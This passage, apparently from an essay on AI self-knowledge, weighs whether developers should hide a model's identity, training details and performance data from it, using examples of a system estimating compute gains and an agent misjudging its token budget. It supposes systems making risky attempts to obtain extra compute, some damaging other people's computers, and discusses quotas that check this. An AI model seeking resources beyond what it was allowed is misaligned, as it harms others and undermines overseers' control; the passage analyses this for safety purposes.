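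A similar doubt applies to compute, because a planner can use a fact about itself without being certain that the fact applies to it. Suppose the system in the machine example reads that a certain model gains 0.15 in its chance of success with each doubling of machines. It thinks there is a 60% chance that it is this model, and that otherwise it would gain 0.05. Its expected gain is 0.6 × 0.15 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.11, which is within the range of 0.10 to 0.20 that leads it to ask for four machines. It would make the same choice as long as it thought it was more likely than not to be that model. Developers who hid the model's name from the system would therefore have to leave it quite unsure of its identity to change that choice.

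Limits on access, such as a quota that only a person can raise, work whatever the system knows about itself.

### What ignorance would cost

Withholding technical details has safety benefits. A system without its own training code can't easily speed up its training, and one that has to discover every detail by testing will be slower and easier to notice. Barkan and colleagues also read their contract experiment as a sign that poor calibration currently limits the risk from AI systems that try to gain resources. A system that can't tell which attempts will succeed will waste effort on many that fail.

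However, overconfidence doesn't make a system try less. The imaginary system that accepts losing contracts because it mistakes a 20% chance of success for 70% would, at similar stakes, also make risky attempts to get more compute that a well-calibrated system would not. About 80% of those attempts would fail. If the failures do no harm and someone notices them, they help developers learn about the problem early. But if they damage other people's computers, developers would have been better off with the well-calibrated system.

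A system with an inaccurate self-model is also worse at ordinary work. Suppose an operator gives an agent a budget of 100,000 tokens for a task that the agent estimates will take 60,000. If the task takes 120,000, the agent runs out after five sixths of the work, and the operator may get nothing for the money. An agent with a better self-model than those Lin and colleagues tested could have warned the operator sooner. An agent that has never had access to its own results can't estimate well how long it will take, so people can't plan around it either.

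Developers also rely on systems to describe their own limits. If a user asks whether an assistant can check a contract or fly a drone, an assistant that doesn't know its own abilities may promise too much or refuse work it could do. Operators' records could replace some of this self-knowledge. An operator could measure a system's response curve and set its budget accordingly without ever showing the system the results. The system would then be worse at choosing between plans, but the operator would still know what to expect from it. This wouldn't work for an agent that has to decide by itself how to divide its time, as more and more agents do.
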